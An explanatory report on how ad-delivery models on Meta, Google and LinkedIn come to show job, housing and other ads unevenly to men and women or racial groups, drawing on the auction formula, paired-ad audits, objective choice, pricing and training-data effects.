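# Implicit bias in ad-targeting models: how data, representation and objective change who sees an ad

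## How an ad platform chooses who sees an ad

Ad-targeting models are implicitly biased when they show different ads to different groups of people, such as women and men, even though nobody programmed them to treat the groups differently and they do not receive group membership as an input. Advertising platforms use these models to choose which of millions of ads to show each time a person scrolls a feed or opens a page. For most ads an uneven audience does little harm; few people mind if a lipstick ad rarely reaches men. It matters more for ads for jobs, housing and credit, because people cannot apply for what they never hear of and US law prohibits discrimination in advertising them. Most of the public evidence concerns Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Its advertising tools let outsiders run experiments, and after a legal settlement in 2022 the company published a description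 of part of its system.

In this report, "implicit bias" always means an unintended difference between groups. The phrase has two other established meanings. In psychology, it means associations that affect a person's judgement of a social group without the person intending or noticing it. An ad model has no such attitudes, and it can produce a difference between groups whatever its engineers think of them. In learning theory, the phrase means a training method's tendency to pick one solution among several that fit the data equally well. That tendency need not involve social groups, though it can affect them. It is called inductive bias here, which is its other common name.

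### Targeting and ad delivery

The advertiser chooses who may see an ad, which is called targeting. The platform chooses who among those people does see it, which is called ad delivery. Suppose a warehouse company wants to hire packers and targets all two million adults within 30 miles of a city, but has the budget for only 10,000 impressions (an impression is one showing of an ad to one person). At most 0.5% of the targeted adults will see the ad, and the platform chooses which ones.

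*Measuring the Harms of Personalization through Advertising* (Ali, 2023) describes the main tools for targeting ads on Facebook. Advertisers can select people by age, gender, location and language, or by interests that the platform infers from behaviour. They can also upload a list of names, email addresses or phone numbers, which Facebook matches to accounts. From such a list, Facebook can build a "lookalike" audience of people similar to those on it.

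Public concern began with these tools. In 2016, ProPublica journalists placed housing ads that excluded users with particular "ethnic affinities" (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, *Discrimination through optimization*, 2019). A settlement with civil rights organisations followed in 2019. Under the resulting rules, advertisers offering housing, jobs or credit may not target by age or gender or use lookalike audiences, and any radius they target around a location must be at least 15 miles (Meta, *Toward fairness in personalized ads*, 2023).

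None of those rules governs delivery. The warehouse company can obey all of them, want applicants of every kind, and still end up with an audience that is mostly men. Delivery also determines a growing share of who sees an ad. Meta (2024) describes Advantage+, a set of tools that automates audience targeting, budgets and bids. An advertiser who turns it on leaves much of the targeting to the platform too.

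### From the advertiser's settings to the next round of training

To place the ad, the company uploads a creative (the text, headline and image), describes its audience, sets a budget and picks an objective, which is the result it asks the platform to maximise. The objective could be reach (as many different people as possible), clicks, or conversions such as completed applications. According to Meta's *Bidding overview*, a guide for software developers, the platform also uses this optimisation goal to decide who gets the ad, and an advertiser who asks for app installs reaches people more likely to install apps. Suppose the warehouse company asks for applications.

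When someone in the target area scrolls towards an empty ad slot, tens of millions of ads are candidates to fill it. Meta explains that this is too many to examine closely in the time available, so a fast retrieval model first cuts them to a few thousand. An ad can be eliminated at this stage, before any auction takes place.

Larger models then rank the remaining ads. Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) describes two stages of ranking. One model runs ahead of time and compresses a person's history, which can contain thousands of clicks, views and purchases, into an embedding. This is a list of numbers that represents the person in later calculations. When an ad slot opens, a second, faster model combines the stored embedding with fresh information about the person and information about the ad.

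The auction uses the estimated action rate, which is the predicted probability that a particular person will do what the advertiser wants after seeing a particular ad. This probability can't be observed directly, only whether the person acts, so the model estimates it from how people with similar histories responded to similar ads.

Whether such a model receives a person's group as an input depends on the group and on the ad. Meta (2025) lists age among the inputs to GEM, the large model behind its ad recommendations, along with location, activity history and the content of the ad. If an ordinary ad is shown to age groups at different rates, the model may therefore be using age directly, which is not implicit bias in the sense defined above. For housing, job and credit ads in the US and Canada, Meta undertook to remove inputs that draw on protected characteristics people have reported about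 themselves, and inputs whose names suggest that they identify such characteristics, "when we find them". Activity history remains an input, and a history of thousands of events can contain a good deal of information about sex or race without stating either.

After an ad wins the auction and appears, the platform records whether the person clicks, applies, hides the ad or scrolls past. These records become training data, so the ads people see now affect the model's later predictions. Each recorded event is a label, which is what the model learns to predict, and it serves as a proxy for the outcome the advertiser wanted. Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026) names two prediction tasks, click rate and conversion rate. GEM also learns from how people respond to posts that are not ads. Meta trains it continuously and transfers what it has learned to hundreds of smaller models that serve the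 ads.

The platform has no record of how people who did not see the warehouse ad would have responded. If the model underestimates someone's chance of applying, the platform shows the ad to other people instead, and it has no response from that person to correct the estimate. Responses from similar people may correct the error if enough of them saw the ad.

### The auction rule and its all-or-nothing effect

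Meta has published the rule that picks the winner. Meta gives it in words, and Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, write it as a formula:

**total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score**

The ad with the highest total value gets the slot. To calculate that value, the platform multiplies the advertiser's bid for a result by the estimated chance of getting that result from this viewer, then adds a quality score. The multiplication gives the value of one impression, so an advertiser who would pay $10 for an application and has a 2% chance of getting one from this viewer should value the impression at 20 cents. The quality score reflects such things as how often people hide the ad and whether its wording is sensational. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance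 Aware Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 paper by Meta engineers (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues), gives the total as advertiser bid plus quality bid. This is equivalent, because "advertiser bid" in that paper already means the value of one impression.

Take a bid of $10 and a quality score of 0.05, and two viewers whose estimated action rates are 2% and 1.5%:

- 10 × 0.020 + 0.05 = 0.25
- 10 × 0.015 + 0.05 = 0.20

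If the best rival ad is worth 0.22 for both viewers, the first sees the warehouse job and the second sees the rival ad. The second viewer's estimated chance of applying is three-quarters of the first's, a difference of only half a percentage point. The break-even rate is 1.7%, since 10 × 0.017 + 0.05 = 0.22, and viewers with a lower estimated rate see the rival ad.

A cutoff can turn a slight difference in predictions into a large difference in audiences. Suppose the estimates for men average 1.8% and those for women average 1.6%, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. If the ad is shown only to people whose estimates are above 1.7%, it reaches about 69% of the men and about 31% of the women. The average estimates differ by an eighth, but with equal numbers of men and women online, the ad reaches more than twice as many men as women.

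Real auctions are less abrupt than this because the rival's value changes from one slot to the next. If the rival's value were 0.19, both of the original viewers would have seen the job ad, and at 0.30 neither would. Over many auctions, each viewer has a higher or lower chance of seeing the ad, and the gap between the groups is usually smaller than in the fixed-rival example. The platform also avoids showing one person the same advertiser's ads in quick succession, and it spreads spending over time with a "pacing multiplier". Meta's *A new system to help ensure ads are delivered fairly* (2023) explains that this multiplier changes an ad's total value.

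Advertisers can observe very little of this process. Most give Meta a budget and let it bid for them, and Imana and colleagues point out that Meta controls the bid, the action rate and the quality score through machine learning and reports none of them to the advertiser. Meta has also changed its definition of the action rate. In the documentation that Ali and colleagues quoted in 2019, "estimated action rates" concerned how users in general responded to an ad, while a separate relevance term covered the individual viewer. By 2023 Meta was defining the rate as one person's likelihood of acting. Other platforms use related rules, and Google's *About the Display Network ad auction* lists bids, campaign goals and a quality score as the basis of its ranking.

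The rival's value can also produce an uneven audience even where the predictions for two groups are identical. If other advertisers pay more to reach women, an ad needs a higher value to win auctions for women, and an ad with a small budget will lose more of them. Ali and colleagues tested this by running the same ad for the same audience with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was more than 55% men at very low budgets and less than 45% men at high ones. They took the idea from Lambrecht and colleagues, whose ads for science and technology education went mostly to men although women clicked on them more often. A more responsive group can still see an ad less often because its responsiveness also attracts competing bids.

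### Skew and the choice of baseline

Skew is a difference between the make-up of the people who saw an ad and a stated baseline, so the same audience can be skewed relative to one baseline but not another. If 60% of the people who saw the warehouse ad were women, that figure alone would not show that delivery was uneven.

One possible baseline is the area's adult population, but more women than men there may use Facebook. Timmaraju and colleagues note that a baseline could also come from a legal mandate or a voluntary commitment. They chose the eligible audience, meaning the people who fit the advertiser's targeting, and weighted each person by how many ads of any kind that person receives. Suppose the eligible audience is 500 women who each receive 60 ads a month and 500 men who each receive 40. Women then account for 30,000 of 50,000 impressions, so the baseline is 60% women although half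 of the eligible people are men. The warehouse ad has no skew against that baseline, but it has a skew of ten percentage points against a simple head count.

One argument for the weighting is that nobody can see an ad while away from the platform. But it takes the advertiser's targeting and the time people spend online as given, and someone who cares about equal access to jobs might not accept either. A more basic problem for outside researchers is that only the platform knows who was eligible and how many ads each of them received.

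### The paired-ad test

Researchers outside the platform get around this by using one ad as the baseline for another. In a paired-ad test, they run two ads at the same time, with the same target audience, budget and objective, and change only what they want to study, such as the image or the job on offer. If more women than men are online, or if women cost more to reach, both ads face the same conditions. Any difference in who sees them must then come from how the platform and its users respond to what differs between the ads.

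Imana and colleagues credit the method to Ali and colleagues, who spent a little over $8,500 on Facebook ads. To avoid influencing the makeup of their audiences, they generated 20 lists of a million random North American phone numbers each, and Facebook matched about 220,000 users on each list. Most of the ads had a budget of $20 a day and ran for about six hours. Every two minutes, a program collected Facebook's figures on who had seen them. Bodybuilding ads could reach an audience that was over 80% men, and cosmetics ads could reach one that was over 90% women. In the most extreme cases among job ads with identical targeting, lumber industry ads reached an audience that was 90% male, and supermarket cashier ads reached one that was 85% female.

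Facebook reports the gender and region of an ad's audience but not its race, so the researchers inferred each viewer's race from the region where the ad was shown. They used North Carolina's public voter records, which state race, to upload a list containing only white voters from one set of regions and only Black voters from another. They also built a list with the regions swapped, to check that they were not simply measuring geography. About a tenth of the deliveries fell outside the chosen regions and could not be used, but this share was similar for every ad. Ads for taxi jobs reached an audience that was 75% Black, and ads for lumber jobs reached one that was 72% white.

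Two audiences will never match exactly, so the test needs a way to rule out luck. Ali and colleagues used the standard difference-of-proportions statistic:

**Z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of, say, women in the two audiences, n₁ and n₂ are the audience sizes, and p is the share of women in both audiences together. The denominator is roughly the gap that chance alone tends to produce. Suppose each ad gets 1,000 impressions, each to a different person, and the audiences are 55% and 45% women. Then p is 0.5, the denominator is √(0.25 × 0.002), or about 0.022, and Z is 0.10 / 0.022, or about 4.5. The researchers required a Z of at least 2.576, which would occur by chance only one time in a hundred, while a Z of at least 4.5 would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 tries.

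The same ten-point gap with 100 people per ad gives a Z of only 1.4, which is too low to show a real difference. With 100,000 people per ad, a one-point gap gives a Z of 4.5 again. Z measures how hard it is to explain a difference by chance, so a very high value can belong to a difference too small to matter. The formula also assumes independent observations, and showing an ad to one woman five times does not give five independent observations of whom the platform selects. Ali and colleagues therefore counted the people each ad reached rather than its impressions.

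Comparing two ads can show that their audiences differ, but not which audience differs from the pool of active users. If one audience is 55% women and the other is 45%, both ads are skewed when half of active users are women, but only the second is skewed when 55% are. The jobs advertised may also call for different qualifications, as lumber work and supermarket work may, and an employer or platform could cite that in its defence. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) extended the method to account for qualifications. It reported a gender skew on Facebook beyond what differences in qualification could justify, and no such skew on LinkedIn. This difference between the platforms makes it hard to argue that skew is an unavoidable result of advertising jobs online.

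### Four sources of difference

A paired-ad test can show that delivery differs, but not which part of the delivery system is responsible. Budgets and rival bids aside, the model can cause a difference in four ways.

The objective determines which action the model predicts. People who click on a warehouse ad may not be the same people who complete the application, so two companies that both want applicants can reach different groups by choosing different objectives. The training data determine what the model can learn. If past warehouse ads went mostly to men, the data contain many responses from men and few from women, so the estimates for women are based on less evidence. Representation, the way the system turns people and ads into numbers, determines which people the model treats as similar, and therefore whose past behaviour raises or lowers a given person's estimate.

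Training also depends on arbitrary details that the data don't settle, such as the random numbers a model starts from. Two runs on the same data with the same objective can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Someone whose estimate is 1.8% in one run and 1.6% in the other sees the warehouse job ad in the first case but not in the second. An advertiser can change the objective in a few seconds, but only the platform can replace the training data, change the representation, or retrain the model to check whether the same people would still see the ad.

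## Objectives that sound alike but reward different things

The warehouse company wants people who will be good packers. The platform has no record of who is a good packer, so the company must choose something the platform can count, such as clicks, applications or times the ad is shown. These all sound like ways of finding staff, but men and women may differ in how often they click, how often they apply and how much it costs to reach them.

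### Clicks, applications and cost

Suppose the warehouse ad gets these results:

| Per 1,000 showings | Men | Women | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 30 | 20 | Men |
| Applications | 3 | 4 | Women |
| Cost | $8 | $12 | Men |
| Cost per application | $2.67 | $3.00 | Men |

If the company buys 10,000 showings, it would get 300 clicks and 30 applications by showing the ad only to men, or 200 clicks and 40 applications by showing it only to women. Maximising clicks therefore favours men, while maximising applications favours women. But most advertisers set a budget rather than a number of showings, so maximising applications usually means finding the cheapest ones. For $120, the company can show the ad 10,000 times to women and get 40 applications, or 15,000 times to men and get 45. Maximising applications on that budget favours men, even though a woman who sees the ad is a third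 more likely to apply than a man who sees it.

Clicks and applications favour different groups because only some of the people who click go on to apply, and that share differs between the groups:

**applications per showing = clicks per showing × applications per click**

The chance that showing the ad leads to an application is the click rate times the share of clicks that lead to an application: 0.03 × 0.10 = 0.003 for men and 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004 for women. A model trained on clicks estimates only the click rate, which is higher for men. If one click in ten led to an application in both groups, ranking them by clicks would also rank them correctly by applications. But the share is twice as high among women, so even a model that predicted every click perfectly would favour men, and more training data would not change that.

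In practice the model ranks individuals, and some women will have higher estimated click rates than most men, so the audience would lean towards men without excluding women. One sensible reason to optimise for clicks is that they are five to ten times as common as applications in this example, so the model has far more events to learn from.

An objective's name can suggest a different outcome from the one the model is trained to predict. In 2021 LinkedIn offered employers an option called "Job Applicants". *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* quotes LinkedIn's description of the option, which said the ads would go to "those most likely to view or click on your job ads". An employer who chose it expecting applications was paying for views and clicks. Even an objective that did optimize for applications would not fully match what the employer wants, since some applicants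 are unsuitable and the platform finds out who was hired only if the employer reports it.

### Changing the label in a health-care model

Nobody outside an ad platform can retrain its model on a different label to see how the audience changes. Researchers have done this in health care, where the same problem arose with much higher stakes.

US health systems use commercial software to identify patients with complex needs for extra care, which has limited places. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined one such program, which predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Sick people generally cost more, which makes cost seem a reasonable measure of need, but access to care was unequal. White patients were more likely to seek treatment, so they ran up higher costs than equally sick minority patients, as *Risk scores, label bias, and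 everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) explains.

The model predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025), a later study of the same problem. But at any given risk score, the Black patients were considerably sicker. The records covered almost 50,000 patients, including 6,079 Black patients. Among those the software rated very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

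They then retrained the model to predict a combination of health and cost. This reduced the bias by 84%, according to HealthExec, a trade publication. The patients and their histories had not changed, so the improvement came from changing the label. Cost per unit of illness differed between Black and white patients, just as applications per click differ between men and women in the warehouse example.

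The 84% figure can't be used to forecast results in advertising. Obermeyer and colleagues studied one algorithm at one academic medical centre, a limit they stated, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) points out. They also had a better label available, because medical records list illnesses as well as bills. A platform that wanted to train on good hires would need employers to report them, and would have to wait months for the data.

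### Changing the objective of a real campaign

An advertiser can run the same ad under two objectives and compare the audiences. The closest real case to the warehouse example is in *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026), a study done with a US state agency that was advertising on Google Search. The ads promoted a government website with advice and grants for people starting businesses. The agency wanted the ads to reach men and women equally, because women owned fewer of the state's businesses.

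The agency's marketing contractor had set up two campaigns, and Corpus and Koenecke analysed 31 weeks of each from 2024. The settings were identical except that the contractor had Google maximise clicks in one campaign and conversions in the other. Both had an average budget of $65 a day and an average target of $2.50 per conversion. A conversion was a second click, on one of several useful links within the website.

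Men made up 55.0% of the audience when Google maximised clicks and 48.6% when it maximised conversions. Men clicked at a higher rate than women in the click campaign, while women converted at a slightly higher rate than men in the conversion campaign. This is the same pattern as in the warehouse example, and an official could easily take the two objectives for the same thing.

Corpus and Koenecke could not establish that the click and conversion rates caused the difference, because Google does not disclose how it set the bids. The conversion campaign leaned slightly towards women overall, but the results varied a lot from week to week, with no consistent direction. The percentages cover only people to whom Google had assigned a gender. Both campaigns also bid on the same keywords in the same state, so each may have taken some showings from the other. The difference of more than six percentage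 points is too large to be chance, but it might have been larger or smaller if the campaigns had run separately.

Changing the objective can also shift the age of an audience while barely changing its balance of men and women. For *Leveraging Facebook for Behavioral Insights*, a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, Zhang (2024) ran ads for an article in a business school magazine. In 2023, Zhang tested a set of ads twice, once with Facebook optimising for clicks and once for views. Women were 46% of the people reached in the click version and 47% in the view version. But people aged 65 or over were 56% of the click audience and 32% of the view audience, while people under 35 were 3% and 20%.

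Testing only for gender differences would have found almost nothing. Zhang doesn't explain why the click audience was so old, and the totals combine ads with quite different designs. The pattern might differ for a job ad, but an employer who chose clicks as the objective would probably want to know if almost nobody under 35 was in the audience.

### Equal qualifications, different employers

Differences in qualifications can obscure the effect of an objective. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* controlled for this by advertising the same kind of job at two employers, one with more men in its workforce and one with more women. Someone who can deliver pizza for Domino's can also deliver groceries for Instacart, so qualifications do not explain a difference in the proportions of men and women the two ads reach.

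They chose three pairs of real job openings and ran each pair on Facebook and LinkedIn in February 2021. Each ad had a budget of $50 and ran for up to a day, with neutral text and a company logo or a picture of its office. They repeated every comparison with three audiences from North Carolina's voter records, each with roughly equal numbers of men and women. On Facebook they chose the "Conversions" objective and on LinkedIn the "Job Applicants" objective. They later repeated the Facebook ads with the "Reach" objective. The table gives the number of audiences, out of three, in which the gap between the paired ads was statistically significant:

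| Job | More men employed | More women employed | Facebook, conversions | LinkedIn, applicants | Facebook, reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's | Instacart | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Software engineer | Nvidia | Netflix | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive | Reeds Jewelers | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The workforces differed widely in their share of women. The researchers cite figures showing that 98% of Domino's drivers were men, while more than half of Instacart's were women. Women held 35% of technical jobs at Netflix and 19% of all jobs at Nvidia. For the sales jobs, the researchers used national figures, in which women made up 62% of sales staff in jewellery stores and 17.9% in car dealerships.

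With the conversion objective, Facebook reproduced these differences every time. In all nine comparisons, the employer with more women on its staff also had more women in its ad's audience. The sales ads gave Z values of 11 or more, where 1.96 was enough to pass the study's threshold. (That threshold allows a false alarm one time in 20, which is looser than the one in 100 that Ali and colleagues allowed.)

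On LinkedIn, only one of the nine comparisons was statistically significant, a sales pair with a Z just above the 1.96 threshold. This is weak evidence of skew, because nine tests, each with a one-in-20 chance of a false alarm, have a 37% chance of producing at least one. The direction of the result is also unclear. The paper calls it the opposite of what the researchers expected, but then describes more women seeing the jewellery ad, which is what they expected.

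The other eight LinkedIn results are weaker evidence of even delivery than they appear. LinkedIn does not report the gender of an ad's audience, so the researchers inferred it from viewers' counties, much as Ali and colleagues inferred race from regions. LinkedIn also hides counties where very few people saw the ad. The paper gives full counts for one of the three audiences. In that audience, 31% to 44% of impressions were in hidden counties, which left 305 to 512 usable impressions per ad. With so few impressions, a gap has to be about six to eight percentage points to pass the threshold.

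In that audience, women made up 54% of the Instacart ad's viewers and 49% of the Domino's ad's, a gap in the same direction as on Facebook but too small to treat as evidence of skew. The sales ads differed in the opposite direction, with 46% women for the jeweller and 52% for the car dealer. The two engineering ads differed by half a percentage point. These differences look more like noise than a pattern. They suggest that LinkedIn had no large, consistent skew like Facebook's, but they don't rule out a small one.

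The experiment cannot show whether LinkedIn's objective caused the contrast. The platforms defined their objectives differently, since Facebook promised to reach people who would take an action on the advertiser's website. The platforms also had different users, user data, training data and models. Most of the Facebook ads used phrases from the job descriptions, while all the LinkedIn ads used generic headlines. Facebook's engineering ads gave similar results with generic headlines, however. LinkedIn had built fairness measures into some of its recommendation systems, but the researchers knew of no public claim that it had done so for ads. Any of these differences, or several together, could account for the contrast. Separating their effects would require changing one at a time inside a single platform, and an advertiser can do that only with the objective.

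### Reach is not a neutral setting

The repeat of the Facebook ads used the reach objective, which does not reward any action by the viewer. If the skew came entirely from predictions of who would act, it should have disappeared.

The gap between the paired ads narrowed for all three jobs, but seven of the nine comparisons still passed the threshold, down from all nine. So the objective contributed to the skew but was not its only cause. The size of its contribution is uncertain because the researchers ran each pair of ads side by side but ran the reach ads separately from the conversion ads. They had also set Facebook's automatic bidding for the conversion ads to get as many clicks as possible, so the experiment compares clicks with showings more than it compares applications with showings.

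An objective that ignores clicks can still lead to skew. One possible route is the quality score in the auction formula, which can vary with how the platform expects people to react to an ad even when the advertiser has asked only for reach. Another is price. Facebook told advertisers that an ad costs less to deliver when the platform expects people to respond well to it. If Facebook expects men to like the Domino's ad more than women do, the ad may cost less to show to men. A system set to reach as many people as possible for $50 will then show it to more men.

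Aleksandra Korolova, one of the researchers, told The Intercept that users' past behaviour was a possible cause. In that case, Korolova said, Facebook "may be overruling advertiser desires for broad and diverse outreach" to suit its own long-term interests. A Facebook spokesperson replied that the system uses many signals to show people the ads "they will be most interested in". In that reply, the spokesperson did not say whether the system also does this when an advertiser asks for reach.

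Zhang's tests support the same conclusion. Some researchers had recommended optimising Facebook experiments for views, assuming this would stop the platform from selecting who sees each ad. Zhang ran five tests that optimised for views or reach, each with several ads for the same article. In all five, the ads reached different mixes of age and gender. Choosing reach therefore does not give an advertiser a random sample of the target audience.

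### Price as part of the objective

In the warehouse example, women see the ad less often under the third objective only because reaching them costs more. That objective doesn't use a prediction of women's interest in the job, and a perfectly accurate model would give the same result.

This follows from the auction formula. If the company bids $2.80 for an application and we ignore the quality score, showing the ad to a man is worth 0.84 cents (0.003 × $2.80), which is more than the price of 0.8 cents. Showing it to a woman is worth 1.12 cents, but the price is 1.2 cents, so the ad wins only the men's slots. Any bid between $2.67 and $3.00 has this effect, while a bid above $3.00 wins both.

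Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, proposed an explanation of this kind for an otherwise puzzling result. They ran a plain Facebook ad about careers in science, technology, engineering and maths in 191 countries, targeting all adults with the same maximum bid per click for men and women. Women clicked on it at a higher rate than men (0.167% against 0.131%), yet Facebook showed it about 2.5 million times to men and 2.0 million times to women. The gap was widest among people aged 35 to 44, where men received 45% more showings than women.

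If the system had optimised only for clicks, it should have favoured women. Lambrecht and Tucker considered other explanations before they turned to price. Women were 54% of Facebook's US users and more active than men, so a shortage of women was not the reason. The gap between the numbers of men and women reached also did not follow World Bank measures of women's education, employment and equality in each country, as it might have if the system had learned local attitudes to women's work.

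They then collected the bids that Facebook recommended for each group. The recommendations averaged 45 cents and were about 5 cents higher for women, with the clearest difference among those aged 25 to 44. Separate data from an online retailer suggested a reason. Women who clicked on the retailer's ads were more likely than men to put something in their basket, so a shop could afford to pay more for a woman's click. On this account, women missed the careers ad mainly because shops bid more to reach them, and the ad, with one maximum bid for everyone, lost more of its auctions for women.

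Lambrecht and Tucker call their evidence for this suggestive, not conclusive. They could see Facebook's recommendations but not the rival bids. Tests on three other platforms also reached more men, but the reasons may not be the same. On Google's display network, women clicked more often and cost slightly more per click, which fits the explanation. On Instagram, women cost nearly twice as much per click, but men clicked more often, so predicted clicks could have contributed to the gap. On Twitter, the spending figures work out at 59 cents per 1,000 showings for women and 71 cents for men, which is the wrong way round. (The bids there were for engagements such as clicks and retweets, so the cost per showing is only a rough guide to competition.)

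The budget experiment by Ali and colleagues is a more direct test because they changed only the daily budget. Men's share of the audience fell as the budget rose, with a correlation of −0.88 when the ads targeted all US users and −0.73 when they targeted the lists of random phone numbers. Ali and colleagues suggest the effect was stronger for all US users because the system had more people to choose from.

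The warehouse example can produce the same trend. Suppose there are 15,000 slots a day for men and 15,000 for women at the prices in the table. If Facebook buys the cheapest applications first, it spends a budget of $120 entirely on men. With $210, it fills all the men's slots and half of the women's, so men make up two-thirds of the showings. With $300, it fills every slot, and the audience is half men and half women. A larger budget makes the audience more like the people who are online because Facebook has less room to be selective.

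Competition for women also fits the results at high budgets, where the actual audience was less than 45% men. That is close to men's share of US Facebook users, which Lambrecht and Tucker put at 46%. Ali and colleagues did not observe the prices of individual ad slots, so this competition remains an inference. But the ad and the target audience were the same throughout, so neither can explain why the share of men fell as the budget rose.

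Splitting a budget evenly between separate campaigns for men and women may not equalize who sees an ad. Corpus and Koenecke tried this with the state agency's click campaign in early 2025. Campaigns targeting men accounted for 49.9% of the spending but 52.2% of the showings. These figures imply that a showing to a woman cost about 10% more, so reaching men and women equally would have required spending more on the women's campaigns.

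The warehouse company does not have this option. When Lambrecht and Tucker tried to run their careers ad for one gender at a time, Facebook rejected it because its anti-discrimination rules barred employment ads from excluding either men or women.

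## The same objective trained on different data

Two platforms can train models for the same objective with the same learning method and show the warehouse ad to different people, because the models were trained on different records. Suppose both models predict clicks, and men and women each click on the ad 2% of the time. One platform has shown it 1,000 times to each group. The other has shown it 1,000 times to men but only 100 times to women, perhaps because an earlier campaign had a small budget and women cost more to reach.

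| Training log | Men: clicks / showings | Estimate for men | Women: clicks / showings | Estimate for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 20 / 1,000 | 2% | 20 / 1,000 | 2% |
| Lopsided | 20 / 1,000 | 2% | 1 / 100 | 1% |

The model trained on the lopsided log scores men twice as high as women, although the two groups behave identically. A real model that doesn't receive sex as an input has no separate count for women, so "women" here means people whose histories resemble those of most women on the platform.

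### Past behaviour that differs between groups

The error in the lopsided log comes from too few showings to women. If women really had clicked less often in the past, a model trained on an accurate log of any size would still favour men. The log would not show why women clicked less, which might be because they liked the work less or because they had learned that warehouses rarely hire them.

In *How Facebook's Advertising Algorithms Can Discriminate By Race and Ethnicity*, Zang (2021) changed the data and kept almost everything else the same. Zang gave Facebook's lookalike tool lists of 10,000 North Carolina voters, each list drawn from a single race or ethnicity, and asked for the 1% of US users most similar to each list. Zang ran this test in January 2020 and again in January 2021.

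Facebook does not report the race of a lookalike audience, so Zang worked it out from estimates of how many people an ad could reach in a day. In 2021, an ad aimed at a million Black voters could reach 299,000 of them. Excluding the lookalike audience built from the source list of Black voters cut this to 160,000, so 139,000 of those voters were in the lookalike audience. The same exclusion removed only 17,000 people from an ad aimed at a million white voters. Black voters therefore made up 89% of the 156,000 people excluded, compared with about 50% if the tool had ignored race and everything related to it.

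| Group on the source list | Same group's share of the overlap, 2020 | Same group's share, 2021 | Share with no preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 83% | 89% | 50% |
| White | 73% | 71% | 50% |
| Asian | 51% | 68% | 33% |
| Hispanic | 71% | 69% | 50% |

The shares rose further when Zang chose voters whose names and ZIP codes were typical of their group. In 2021, the Black share reached 94% and the Asian share 100%, although Facebook rounds its estimates to the nearest thousand, which may have hidden a few people from other groups. Zang also cites a 2019 study in which a list of women produced a lookalike audience that was 96.1% women.

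Because the tool and the audience size stayed the same, the differences must have come from the make-up of the list. But a real employer's customer list is usually mixed, so its effect would probably be weaker. The tool is also part of targeting, not ad delivery, and by then US job advertisers had to use a restricted version of it.

Zang could not tell from outside which information the tool used. *Solving the problem of racially discriminatory advertising on Facebook*, Zang's summary for Brookings, points to differences in online behaviour and to friendships. Zang cites research showing that, on average, a white American's social network is 91% white and a Black American's is 83% Black. Location probably played a part too. The audience for the Black list covered 1% of US users but included 46% of the Black North Carolina voters whom Facebook could reach (139,000 of 299,000). Because all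 the lists came from North Carolina, the state can't explain the racial differences, but neighbourhoods within it might.

A model can also learn from behaviour that reflects prejudice. For *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, Sweeney (2013) searched for 2,184 full names on Google.com and Reuters.com, which carried ads supplied by Google. Many searches brought up ads for Instant Checkmate, a company that sells public records. Some of these ads were neutral, while others suggested the person had been arrested. On Reuters.com, names given mostly to Black babies were 25% more likely to bring up an arrest ad.

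The differences between individual names were often larger. The word "arrest" appeared in 81% to 86% of the company's ads for people called DeShawn, Darnell or Jermaine, and in 23% to 29% of those for people called Geoffrey, Jill or Emma. Some names were exceptions, such as Dustin, a mostly white name with 81%. The ads appeared whether or not the company had an arrest record for anyone with that name.

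One possible explanation is the way Google learned which ads to show. An advertiser could supply several texts for the same search, and Google at first showed each equally often. It then showed the texts that got more clicks more often. If people searching for Black-sounding names clicked on arrest ads more often, the system would learn to show those ads beside such names. The ads would harm the person being searched for, who might never see them.

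Sweeney could not establish whether this had happened, because only Google had the click records needed to check. Instant Checkmate might have supplied more arrest ads for Black-sounding names, although the company told her it assigned ad texts by last name, not first name. If that is true, the difference arose after Google received the texts, which makes learning from clicks more plausible.

### Too few examples from a small group

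The uncertainty in an estimated click rate depends on the number of showings:

**standard error = √[p(1 − p) / n]**

Here p is the true click rate and n is the number of showings. The standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance. With a true rate of 2%, it is about 1.4 percentage points after 100 showings and 0.4 points after 1,000. At that rate, the chance of an estimate of 1% or lower is 40% after 100 showings, but only about 1% after 1,000. The single click from women in the lopsided log is therefore unsurprising.

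Chance can also make the estimate too high. After 100 showings, there is a 32% chance that the estimate will be 3% or more. A small sample makes the estimate for women less reliable but doesn't by itself bias it against them.

There can also be less data about a group because its members leave fewer traces online. Tucker (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic exclusion*, points out that older and poorer people generate less data because they are less likely to have broadband or a smartphone. Tucker is mainly concerned with what happens after training, when even a well-trained model may have too little information about a particular person to make a good prediction, or any prediction at all.

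Such people are also easy to miss when checking for skew, because a comparison of the men and women in an ad's audience leaves out anyone to whom Google assigns no gender. Corpus and Koenecke note that these people are more likely to have a small online footprint, which is associated with lower income, or to be non-binary.

### Labels that are missing more often for one group

Even a log with many showings to both groups can lack some of the labels. Since 2021, Apple has required other companies' apps to ask users for permission before tracking them. If someone refuses, a platform may not be able to link an ad it showed them to an application they later completed in another company's app. About half of app users consent, according to figures from the measurement company AppsFlyer in Advanced Television's *Data* (2025).

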